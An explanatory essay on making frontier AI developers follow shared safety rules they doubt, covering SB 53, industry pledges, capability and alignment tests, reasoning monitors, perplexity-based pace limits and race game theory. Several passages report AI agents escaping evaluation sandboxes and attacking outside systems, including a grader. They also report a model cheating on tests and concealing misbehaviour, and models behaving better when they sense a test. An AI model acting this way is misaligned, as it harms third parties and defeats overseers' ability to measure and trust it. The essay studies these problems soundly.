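# Binding AI developers to shared safety rules they doubt

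## What does it mean to bind a developer to a safety rule it doubts?

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments, researchers and some of the companies themselves want all of these companies to follow common safety rules, such as tests before release, outside auditors and limits on the pace of development. Binding a developer to a rule means giving it a reason to comply that still holds when it would rather not. Firms in any industry have commercial motives for backing out of safety rules. Some AI companies are also in the odder position of having to spend money to comply with particular rules they think don't work.

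Suppose a government asks five developers to run the same test before releasing a new model. The test is a set of questions about handling dangerous viruses, and a model that answers too many correctly has to wait for extra safeguards. Four developers agree. The fifth has studied the questions and thinks the score shows nothing, because the answers are in textbooks and the difficult part of making a weapon is laboratory work that no quiz measures. This company may worry about biological weapons more than the other four do, but it is still a doubting developer, which here means one that thinks a given rule does little to reduce risk, whatever it thinks of the risk itself.

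The United States came close to this situation in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order asking for a month of access to advanced models before their release. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the fifth developer is an invention. (A public welcome doesn't reveal much about what a company's own researchers think of a test, though.)

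Whether anybody can make the fifth developer run the test is a separate question from whether running it lowers the chance of a disaster. A government could perfectly enforce a worthless test, and a very good test could have only the five developers' signed agreement behind it.

### Developers, evaluations and frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A rule that covers all of them needs a more precise definition, such as the one in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 elementary calculations, counting both the original training and later modifications. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have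 annual revenue above $500 million. Because the most capable models change over time, the California Department of Technology must reconsider these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could check which developers the definitions cover.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. Evaluations differ a lot. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices, checked how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open-source benchmark. A company could reasonably trust the uplift trials but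 doubt the benchmark score.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development.

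METR found twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, but the policies differ. Nine include capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, so that a poor attempt isn't mistaken for a lack of ability. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it finds them more flexible. Meta's policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend).

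A shared rule is a safety or evaluation requirement that applies to several developers at once. Its most obvious benefit is that it makes their results easier to compare. If one developer pushes its model hard in a test and another doesn't, their scores are hard to compare. California's legislators gave a similar reason for acting. They found that the large developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

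Companies could also improve their safety frameworks by copying one another. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would reach 54 percent, triple the median. These scores rate documents, and a company with a high score might still do little to reduce risk. But they suggest that a common standard could draw on existing practices and still require much more than the typical company now promises.

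A shared rule also changes who can amend the rules a developer follows. A developer that doubts its own framework can rewrite it, so it never has to follow a framework it doubts for long. It can't rewrite a shared rule alone, so everyone bound by the rule has to deal with its doubts.

### Four kinds of doubt

"This rule is pointless" can mean several things, and made-up numbers help to separate them. Suppose a developer loses 6 units by running the virus test, and an accident would cause a loss of 100 units. The test is then worth running if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 6 percentage points.

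The fifth developer thinks the test doesn't lower that chance at all. If it is right, the size of the danger is irrelevant, and the test would be useless even if an accident caused a loss of 10,000. The test may fail to measure the ability in question, or it may measure the ability well but change nothing because the developer releases the model whatever the score. The first problem calls for evidence about the test, such as a trial of whether models with high scores help novices more. The second calls for a fixed consequence for a bad score. A bigger fine would get the test run, but it would solve neither problem, so the reduction in risk would still be zero.

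A developer's doubt about a safety rule can be right at one time and wrong later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them in the extra time, but that slowing down makes sense now.

A different developer might accept that the test works but think the risk is too small to justify it. If the chance of an accident is 2 percent, the company loses 6 by running even a perfect test and saves only 2. More proof that the test is accurate won't persuade this company, but evidence about the danger or a less burdensome rule might. The White House's move from 90 days of access to a month makes the rule easier to accept, whatever the reason for it. Another option is to narrow the rule to the developers most likely to cause harm, and California's legislators said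 they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The loss of 100 depends on whose losses are counted. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. Much of that loss would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own share may find the rule too expensive even if it has the facts right. More research on the risk won't change that conclusion, so the remedy is to make the developer bear more of the loss.

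A developer may also say it has a better method than the one the rule requires. Suppose the virus test lowers the chance of an accident by 8 points at a cost of 6, and the developer's own method achieves the same reduction at a cost of 3. The developer accepts the rule's aim, so the natural answer is equivalent compliance, which means permission to meet that aim by another method shown to work as well. SB 53 does something similar for incident reports by letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer that chooses the federal standard must declare its choice, and if it then fails to meet that standard, it also violates California law. Two reporting duties are simple to compare, but for two ways of testing a model, somebody has to decide what counts as equivalent. Each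 exception also makes developers' results harder to compare, and comparability was one reason for having a shared rule.

The last kind of doubt is that the rule does harm. Here the test raises the chance of an accident, say by one point, so the developer pays 6 and expects to lose another 1. Tests can cause such harm. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. A properly sealed environment might have prevented all four, so they don't show that the evaluations were a bad idea. Publishing a detailed safety report can also do harm by helping an attacker, and SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect cybersecurity and public safety.

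If a developer objects that a rule is itself dangerous, someone with the power to change or suspend the test it requires has to hear the objection before the test starts. When a rule is merely useless, the developer can comply now and argue later, and the worst outcome is wasted money.

A company can hold several of these doubts at once, and one that just dislikes the cost has an incentive to voice whichever doubt sounds best. How it reacts when others try to address that doubt is some evidence of what it really thinks. For example, a developer that claims to have a better method but won't let anybody compare it with the rule was probably objecting to the cost.

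### From a pledge to a law

A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no set penalty for breaking it. A commitment is enforceable when others can detect a breach, someone other than the promiser judges it, and a penalty follows. Several arrangements fall between a bare promise and a statute, and the fifth developer can serve as an example for each.

The weakest way to bind a developer is a public pledge. Journalists, rivals or campaigners may notice a breach, public opinion judges it, and the penalty is bad press. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed such a pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026, but Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk, which makes it hard to say when a company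 has let a risk grow too large. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. The fifth developer could sign a text like this without changing what it does.

A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its written commitments, but the developer judges whether it has kept them, and a breach usually leads to an explanation or a new version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. New versions also come quickly. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.3 in May, and then to 3.4, according to the index in METR's *Published company policies*. Some revisions are surely improvements, but a developer free to revise its own framework could drop the virus questions a week before a release.

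In an audited pledge, an outside assessor looks for breaches, the company's own board judges the assessor's findings, and the company then fixes the fault or accepts the embarrassment. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a pledge of this type. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. An auditor can see far more than a journalist can, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. The fifth developer might therefore pass its audit without ever running the virus test.

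Under a contract, the other party watches for a breach, a court or arbitrator rules on it, and the developer pays damages or loses the deal. A cloud company could rent out its chips on condition that the developer runs the test, or a government agency could refuse to buy models that haven't been tested this way. How much either can demand depends on how badly the developer needs the deal. Rivals could also sign such a contract with one another, but they would have to make sure it complied with competition law.

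When a safety rule is law, a public authority looks for breaches, a court judges them, and a fine or an order follows. To help authorities find breaches, California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, requires large developers to also send in regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A court can enforce the framework, but a developer might decide that the fine is cheaper than compliance.

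SB 53 also shows that a law can bind a developer firmly without binding it to a rule it doubts. The act requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developer writes the framework itself. The fifth developer could leave out the virus questions, explain how it tests for biological danger instead, and still comply fully. If it had included the questions, it could later remove them, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. So the five arrangements rank how hard it is for a company to escape a promise it has made, and the ranking is rough, because a precise contract may be harder to escape than a vague statute. The ranking doesn't measure whether every developer makes the same promise or whether keeping it makes anyone safer.

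### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026, the danger these rules address was mostly a forecast. That year, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) began to reach external systems while developers were testing them. Besides the Anthropic cases, Mascellino mentions testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta. In the most serious incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, and that they also tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. In September he called on the industry to slow down together, which would mean rules for companies that don't share his view of the danger. On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu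 (2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

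## Which safety rules do developers and researchers doubt, and on what evidence?

The White House accord does not specify what its minimum standards will contain. They could include capability tests with thresholds, alignment tests, monitoring of a model's written reasoning, or limits on the pace of development. Each has serious critics, and some of the strongest evidence against them comes from the people who run the tests.

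### Capability tests with thresholds

Capability tests are supposed to show a developer when its model needs stronger safeguards, and one of the best-known measures is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model a large set of software tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours.

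*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every four months. This regular trend counts in favour of the measure because it lets a developer prepare safeguards before needing them.

The trouble came with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in June 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated it before release, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

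| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Under a hypothetical shared rule requiring extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, two developers could honestly reach opposite conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. Its horizon would be far below the threshold by METR's standard method and far above it if cheating counted as success. The developers could end the dispute by agreeing on a scoring method, but they still wouldn't know which number is right, because cheating on a task leaves it unclear whether the model could have done it properly.

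METR considers none of the three numbers robust. One reason is that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. Because the main number was unreliable, the assessment rested on expert judgement, which is harder for a developer to predict than the result of applying a fixed threshold.

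METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America contrasts these results with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

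That contrast matters because most benchmarks consist of work that software can check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they therefore overstate what models can do in a real job. His best evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Months earlier, METR's lowest estimate gave GPT-5.6 Sol an even chance of completing work that would take a person more than eleven hours. The two measures use different tasks and criteria for success, so the gap doesn't prove either one wrong. But these abilities clearly can't be measured with an engineer's precision, and a threshold in hours would mean different things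 depending on which measure it used. OpenAI's results also vary widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

Developers sometimes stop trusting a measure. In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, and withdrew its confidence in the benchmark. If a shared rule had named it, developers would have had to keep running it until somebody amended the rule.

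### Alignment tests

An alignment test should show how a model behaves when it has a chance to deceive people or break its instructions. But a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then measured covert actions, such as withholding information the user needed. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. This is good evidence that the tests can detect a difference between two versions of a model.

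However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that somebody might be testing them, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. The study therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

How much this matters depends on how many dangerous models would pass. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and harmless models always pass. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, only about 1 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. If it catches 20 percent, because dangerous models usually recognise the test, about 8 percent of the models that pass are dangerous, which is little better than the 10 percent before testing. In both cases, every model that fails is dangerous. So a developer could sensibly doubt a rule that clears any model that passes, while supporting a rule that requires every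 developer to run the test and act on failures.

METR found a related problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches and reports obvious misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse. It might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't settle whether it has, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

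OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that current methods of auditing alignment will degrade further and that models will become more aware of being tested, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, often another AI model, checks these steps for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. A shared rule could require developers to run such monitors. It could also forbid them to penalise a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought, since this may teach the model to hide its intentions.

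Models' written reasoning has already been useful. Apollo Research and OpenAI could see that models suspected they were being tested because the models wrote it down. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought and for monitoring its internal use of models extensively enough to uncover real incidents, though that monitoring may have covered more than the written reasoning.

The evidence against relying on monitoring is more recent. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitorability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had decreased. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said more generally that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. A company selling a model has good reason to call it easy to monitor, so OpenAI probably didn't make this up, and outsiders can give the admission some weight even without the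 underlying measurements.

This doubt is mostly about how long chain-of-thought monitoring will keep working. A rule that requires it could be worthwhile today but nearly useless for a model whose reasoning no longer reveals much. A rule could instead require developers to demonstrate a minimum level of monitorability by any method that works. That rule would become harder to meet as chain-of-thought monitoring failed, and a developer without a replacement would have to stop.

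### Limits on the pace of development

A limit on the pace of AI development is meant to give safety research time to catch up, not to test a model. It works only if capabilities are advancing faster than that research and developers use the extra time to catch up.

There is some evidence that capabilities are outpacing it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusually deep access studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the result as a rate of progress roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

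Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A rival that doubts the need for a slowdown therefore has to trust conclusions drawn largely from material it hasn't seen.

There is less evidence on whether extra time would help. OpenAI reports that its documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026, and that they grew faster after its response to the Hugging Face attack. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. A developer can evidently move people to safety work, but neither fact shows how much safer its models became.

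Amodei wants the industry to slow down but opposes a full pause. Mowshowitz's account of Amodei's second essay on pacing lists his three objections to a pause: authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first, the world would lose AI's benefits, and developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to manage the first problem, and he finds no argument in the essay for the third claim. Naam's figures support a different objection. If agents are much worse at real research than benchmarks suggest, a dangerous acceleration may be further off, and a limit imposed now would give people time that nobody yet knows how to use.

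### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

To limit the pace of development, developers need a way to measure it. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. OpenAI adopted the idea as policy on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman.

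A language model reads text in small units called tokens and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts the tokens that actually follow. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent would score 0. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric average probability of about 37 percent, and a score of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

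OpenAI calculated its scores on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He uses perplexity mainly because it might give warning of abilities that nobody anticipated, whereas a benchmark measures only the abilities people thought to test.

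OpenAI proposes that limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence should change as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer should show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. Perplexity and other evaluations would help define the thresholds. To pass the first one, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. OpenAI doesn't specify a number for that threshold or say who would enforce it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

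Pachocki admits that scores on his measure, which Mint's *Explained* quotes at length, are hard to compare across companies because developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. Scores per token also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each predict a 100-byte passage with a total loss of 20 bits. A model that divides the passage into 20 tokens scores 1.0 per token, and a model that divides it into 25 scores 0.8. Both score 0.2 per byte.

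Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte for this reason. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are directly comparable only because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use its test text. Other companies would need a common text that none of them had trained on, and some way to prove they hadn't.

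Perplexity would still miss large gains in ability even if the comparison were fairer. It measures what a model learns from predicting text in its initial training, and it doesn't improve when a model learns to reason step by step, which makes the model much more capable. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they came almost three years apart. A limit set just below those scores would have missed nearly all the progress of that period.

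Pachocki also doesn't know the lowest possible score, since some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will accompany larger gains in ability. The score would then be least precise for the models that regulators need to measure most precisely.

Researchers have mostly welcomed the disclosure but doubt that perplexity is enough on its own to set safety limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many possible limits on pace. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

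### Sincere and convenient doubts

Some of these disputes are factual, and studies could settle them. METR could repair the bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited and run the tasks again. Researchers could train a model to misbehave and see whether an alignment test detects it. Several companies could score their models on the same secret text and check whether the scores predict results on tasks that outsiders choose afterwards.

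It is much harder to study whether a slower pace prevents accidents. Nobody can run the same year twice, with and without a limit, and the accidents are thought to be rare. Developers may have to decide on a limit before the factual dispute is settled.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and a perfect measure of intelligence wouldn't settle that question. Two people could also agree on the risk of moving quickly but disagree about how much of it to accept to get medical treatments sooner.

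Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its redactions, but a company can have a legitimate reason for secrecy and still make a weak argument. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice in 2025 partly because of legal uncertainty, which is not evidence about whether the code's tests work.

To tell sincere doubt from convenient doubt, an outsider can look for actions that a sincere doubter would take easily but a company looking for an excuse would find hard. A developer that really thinks the virus test is meaningless can say, before anyone runs a trial, what result would change its mind. It can also show that it ignores the test in its own decisions. If it tells regulators that a benchmark is worthless but uses it to decide when to release a model, its doubt is probably convenient.

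OpenAI's concern about pace is more believable because it published its perplexity scores even though doing so gave rivals a clearer view of its progress. But OpenAI also chose the measure and supplied the test text, so the proposed limit could favor it even if its concern is sincere.

An evaluator inside the company can see evidence that the public can't. In its study of Anthropic, METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Its terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were weaker, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

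Even a careful investigation of a company's motives has limited value, because the company can raise a doubt for selfish reasons and still be right. For example, a benchmark that rejects correct answers is flawed regardless of who complains about it. Motives matter most when the evidence is secret or missing and outsiders have to take a developer's word.

Anthropic's motives for its response to the perplexity proposal are unclear. The company has said that it prefers capability evaluations, but Mowshowitz complains that it has neither published its own scores nor named a specific alternative. It could be protecting a secret or avoiding a limit, but he also offers an innocent explanation. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public and is in a "quiet period" until 14 December 2026, during which a new disclosure could expose it to lawsuits. Anthropic says in its share prospectus that the call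 to pace the frontier doesn't describe its own development or release timelines. That may be legal caution, or it may mean that Anthropic will slow down only if its rivals do. Its silence will be harder to excuse after the quiet period ends, although it could still face legal questions about why the scores weren't in the prospectus.

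## Why would developers want a rule that binds all of them?

A company that says it will slow down only if its rivals do may be describing its position accurately, though it may also be looking for an excuse. It pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, because any accident it prevents would have hurt its rivals too. Meanwhile, rivals that skip this work can spend what they save on getting ahead. So every company may prefer that all of them take care, even though each may do best if it skips the safety work while the others do it.

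Economists call this a collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define it as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Cooperating here means keeping safety work at an acceptable level, and companies that do so can still compete on everything else. Some collective action problems benefit the public. For example, companies in a price war would all earn more if they stopped, but their customers would pay more. When companies compete by cutting safety work, the public loses too.

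A company in this position has a reason to ask for regulation of itself. Microsoft did so in 2018, as Askell and colleagues note, when it called for a law that would make companies invest in safeguards for facial recognition. A company that built the safeguards alone might never have recovered the cost. (Large companies may also like regulation because smaller rivals find it harder to afford. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, cite critics who fear that government intervention in AI would mainly protect established firms.)

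### Two firms and one rule

Suppose two developers are considering the virus test, and both believe the same numbers. As before, running the test costs a firm 6 and an accident costs it 100, whichever of the two causes it. The test lowers the probability of an accident by 5 percentage points, so a firm that runs it saves itself 5 and saves its rival 5. A firm that skips the test while its rival runs it also gains 5 at the rival's expense, for example by releasing its model first and taking customers. Measured against the case in which neither runs the test, a firm's payoffs are:

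| | Rival follows the rule | Rival skips it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm follows the rule | 4 | −6 |
| Firm skips it | 10 | 0 |

When both firms follow the rule, each pays 6 and saves 10, for a net gain of 4. A firm that follows it alone pays 6, saves 5 and loses 5 in business, for a net loss of 6.

If its rival follows the rule, a firm gets 10 by skipping it and 4 by following it. If the rival skips the rule, the firm gets 0 by skipping it and −6 by following it. Skipping is better by 6 in both cases, so both firms skip and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had followed the rule. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when neither firm is careless or wrong about the danger.

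A rule that binds both firms removes the outcomes in which only one follows it. Each firm then compares a payoff of 4 if both follow the rule with 0 if neither does, so it wants the rule, mainly because it binds the other firm.

To see how far this depends on the numbers, let c be the cost of the rule, e the reduction in the probability of an accident, L the loss from an accident, and d the competitive gain from skipping. If both firms follow, each gets 2eL − c, so it wants the pact when eL is more than c/2. By skipping, a firm avoids c, gives up eL, and either takes d from a rival that follows or avoids losing d to a rival that skips. It is tempted to skip when eL is less than c + d. A firm therefore both wants the pact and is tempted to break it when

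c/2 < eL < c + d

In the example, eL is 5 and the limits are 3 and 11. If the test lowered the chance of an accident by less than 3 points, neither firm would want the pact. If it lowered it by more than 11 points, both would run the test without a pact.

That range covers two different problems. Up to 6 points, the problem is free riding. Even if skipping the test brought no competitive gain, a firm wouldn't give up 6 points to save itself 5, although the two firms together would save 10. Between 6 and 11 points, a firm would run the test if it had no rival. At 8 points, for example, the test alone would leave the firm 2 points ahead, but a firm that runs it when its rival doesn't also loses 5 in business and ends up at −3. Preventing firms from profiting from each other's delays would solve this second problem but not free riding.

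### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues list five factors that give a company more reason to cooperate. Four of them are the four payoffs in the table, and the fifth is how likely each firm thinks the other is to follow. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research, adds examples, mostly from other industries:

| Factor | Term in the two-firm example | Example from OpenAI |
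| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | The probability that the rival follows | Companies can disclose how much they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | The 4 each firm gets if both follow | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to improve their methods |
| Low exposure | The −6 for following alone | Manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell electronics in the EU, so those that switched lost little if another didn't |
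| Low advantage | The 10 for skipping alone | A non-standard USB connector doesn't fit most devices |
| Shared downside | The 0 each firm gets if neither follows | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body |

A cheaper test would help by raising both the 4 and the −6. A smaller competitive gain would also raise the −6 and would lower the 10.

Trust alone does not give a firm a reason to follow the rule here. If a firm believes its rival will follow with probability p, it expects 10p − 6 from following and 10p from skipping. Skipping is better by 6 whatever the value of p, so even a firm that is certain its rival will follow does better by free riding.

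Making the outcome worse for both firms when neither follows the rule may not be enough either. Suppose that payoff falls from 0 to −7. A firm whose rival skips the rule would now rather follow it, at −6, than skip too. But it would still much prefer to skip while the rival follows, so each firm may hold out in the hope that the other gives in.

### When trust would be enough

In an assurance game, a firm wants to follow the rule as long as it expects its rival to follow it too. The two-firm example becomes an assurance game if the precautions protect people only when both firms take them. Suppose the rule requires both firms' models to refuse to help with a virus. A user refused by one model can go to the other, so the rule lowers the chance of an accident by 12 points if both firms follow it and not at all if only one does. Each firm gets 6 if both follow the rule, while a firm that skips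 it alone gets only the competitive gain of 5.

A firm that follows the rule alone now ends up at −11, so it needs to be very sure that its rival will follow too. The minimum probability is (c + d) divided by the joint benefit, which is 11/12, or about 92 percent. If the joint benefit were 20, 55 percent would be enough. Inspections could provide that confidence without any need for fines.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, applies this idea to the race to build superintelligence. Each player chooses to build or pause, and a misaligned superintelligence dooms both, whoever builds it. If one player has paused, the other does better by pausing too when the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. A player who thinks the loss from doom is nine times the value of winning should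 prefer a mutual pause if the probability of doom is above 10 percent. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. A commenter thinks some leaders may be close to that second case because they expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death.

The post is about whether to build at all, and a player who builds alone takes on the whole risk of doom. Skipping one test among many changes that risk much less. The race as a whole could therefore be an assurance game while many of the proposed rules are prisoner's dilemmas, and developers who sincerely agree to avoid catastrophe might still skip the virus test.

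### Racing to the precipice

With more than two developers, each also has to think about how close the others are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

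A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − h, where h measures the enmity between teams. At h = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at h = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly, by x, raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning is worth sh more than losing, where s is the safety level that all the teams chose. But the cut also adds x to the chance of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Gain and cost balance when

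s = μ/(hn)

with a maximum of 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they mind losing more. They take more precautions when μ is large, because differences in skill then usually decide the race and cutting corners helps less.

If every team knows everyone's skill, safety depends on the gap between the best two. A leader far ahead can afford to be careful, but a leader with a close rival has to take risks to stay in front. With μ = 2 and h = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

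| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
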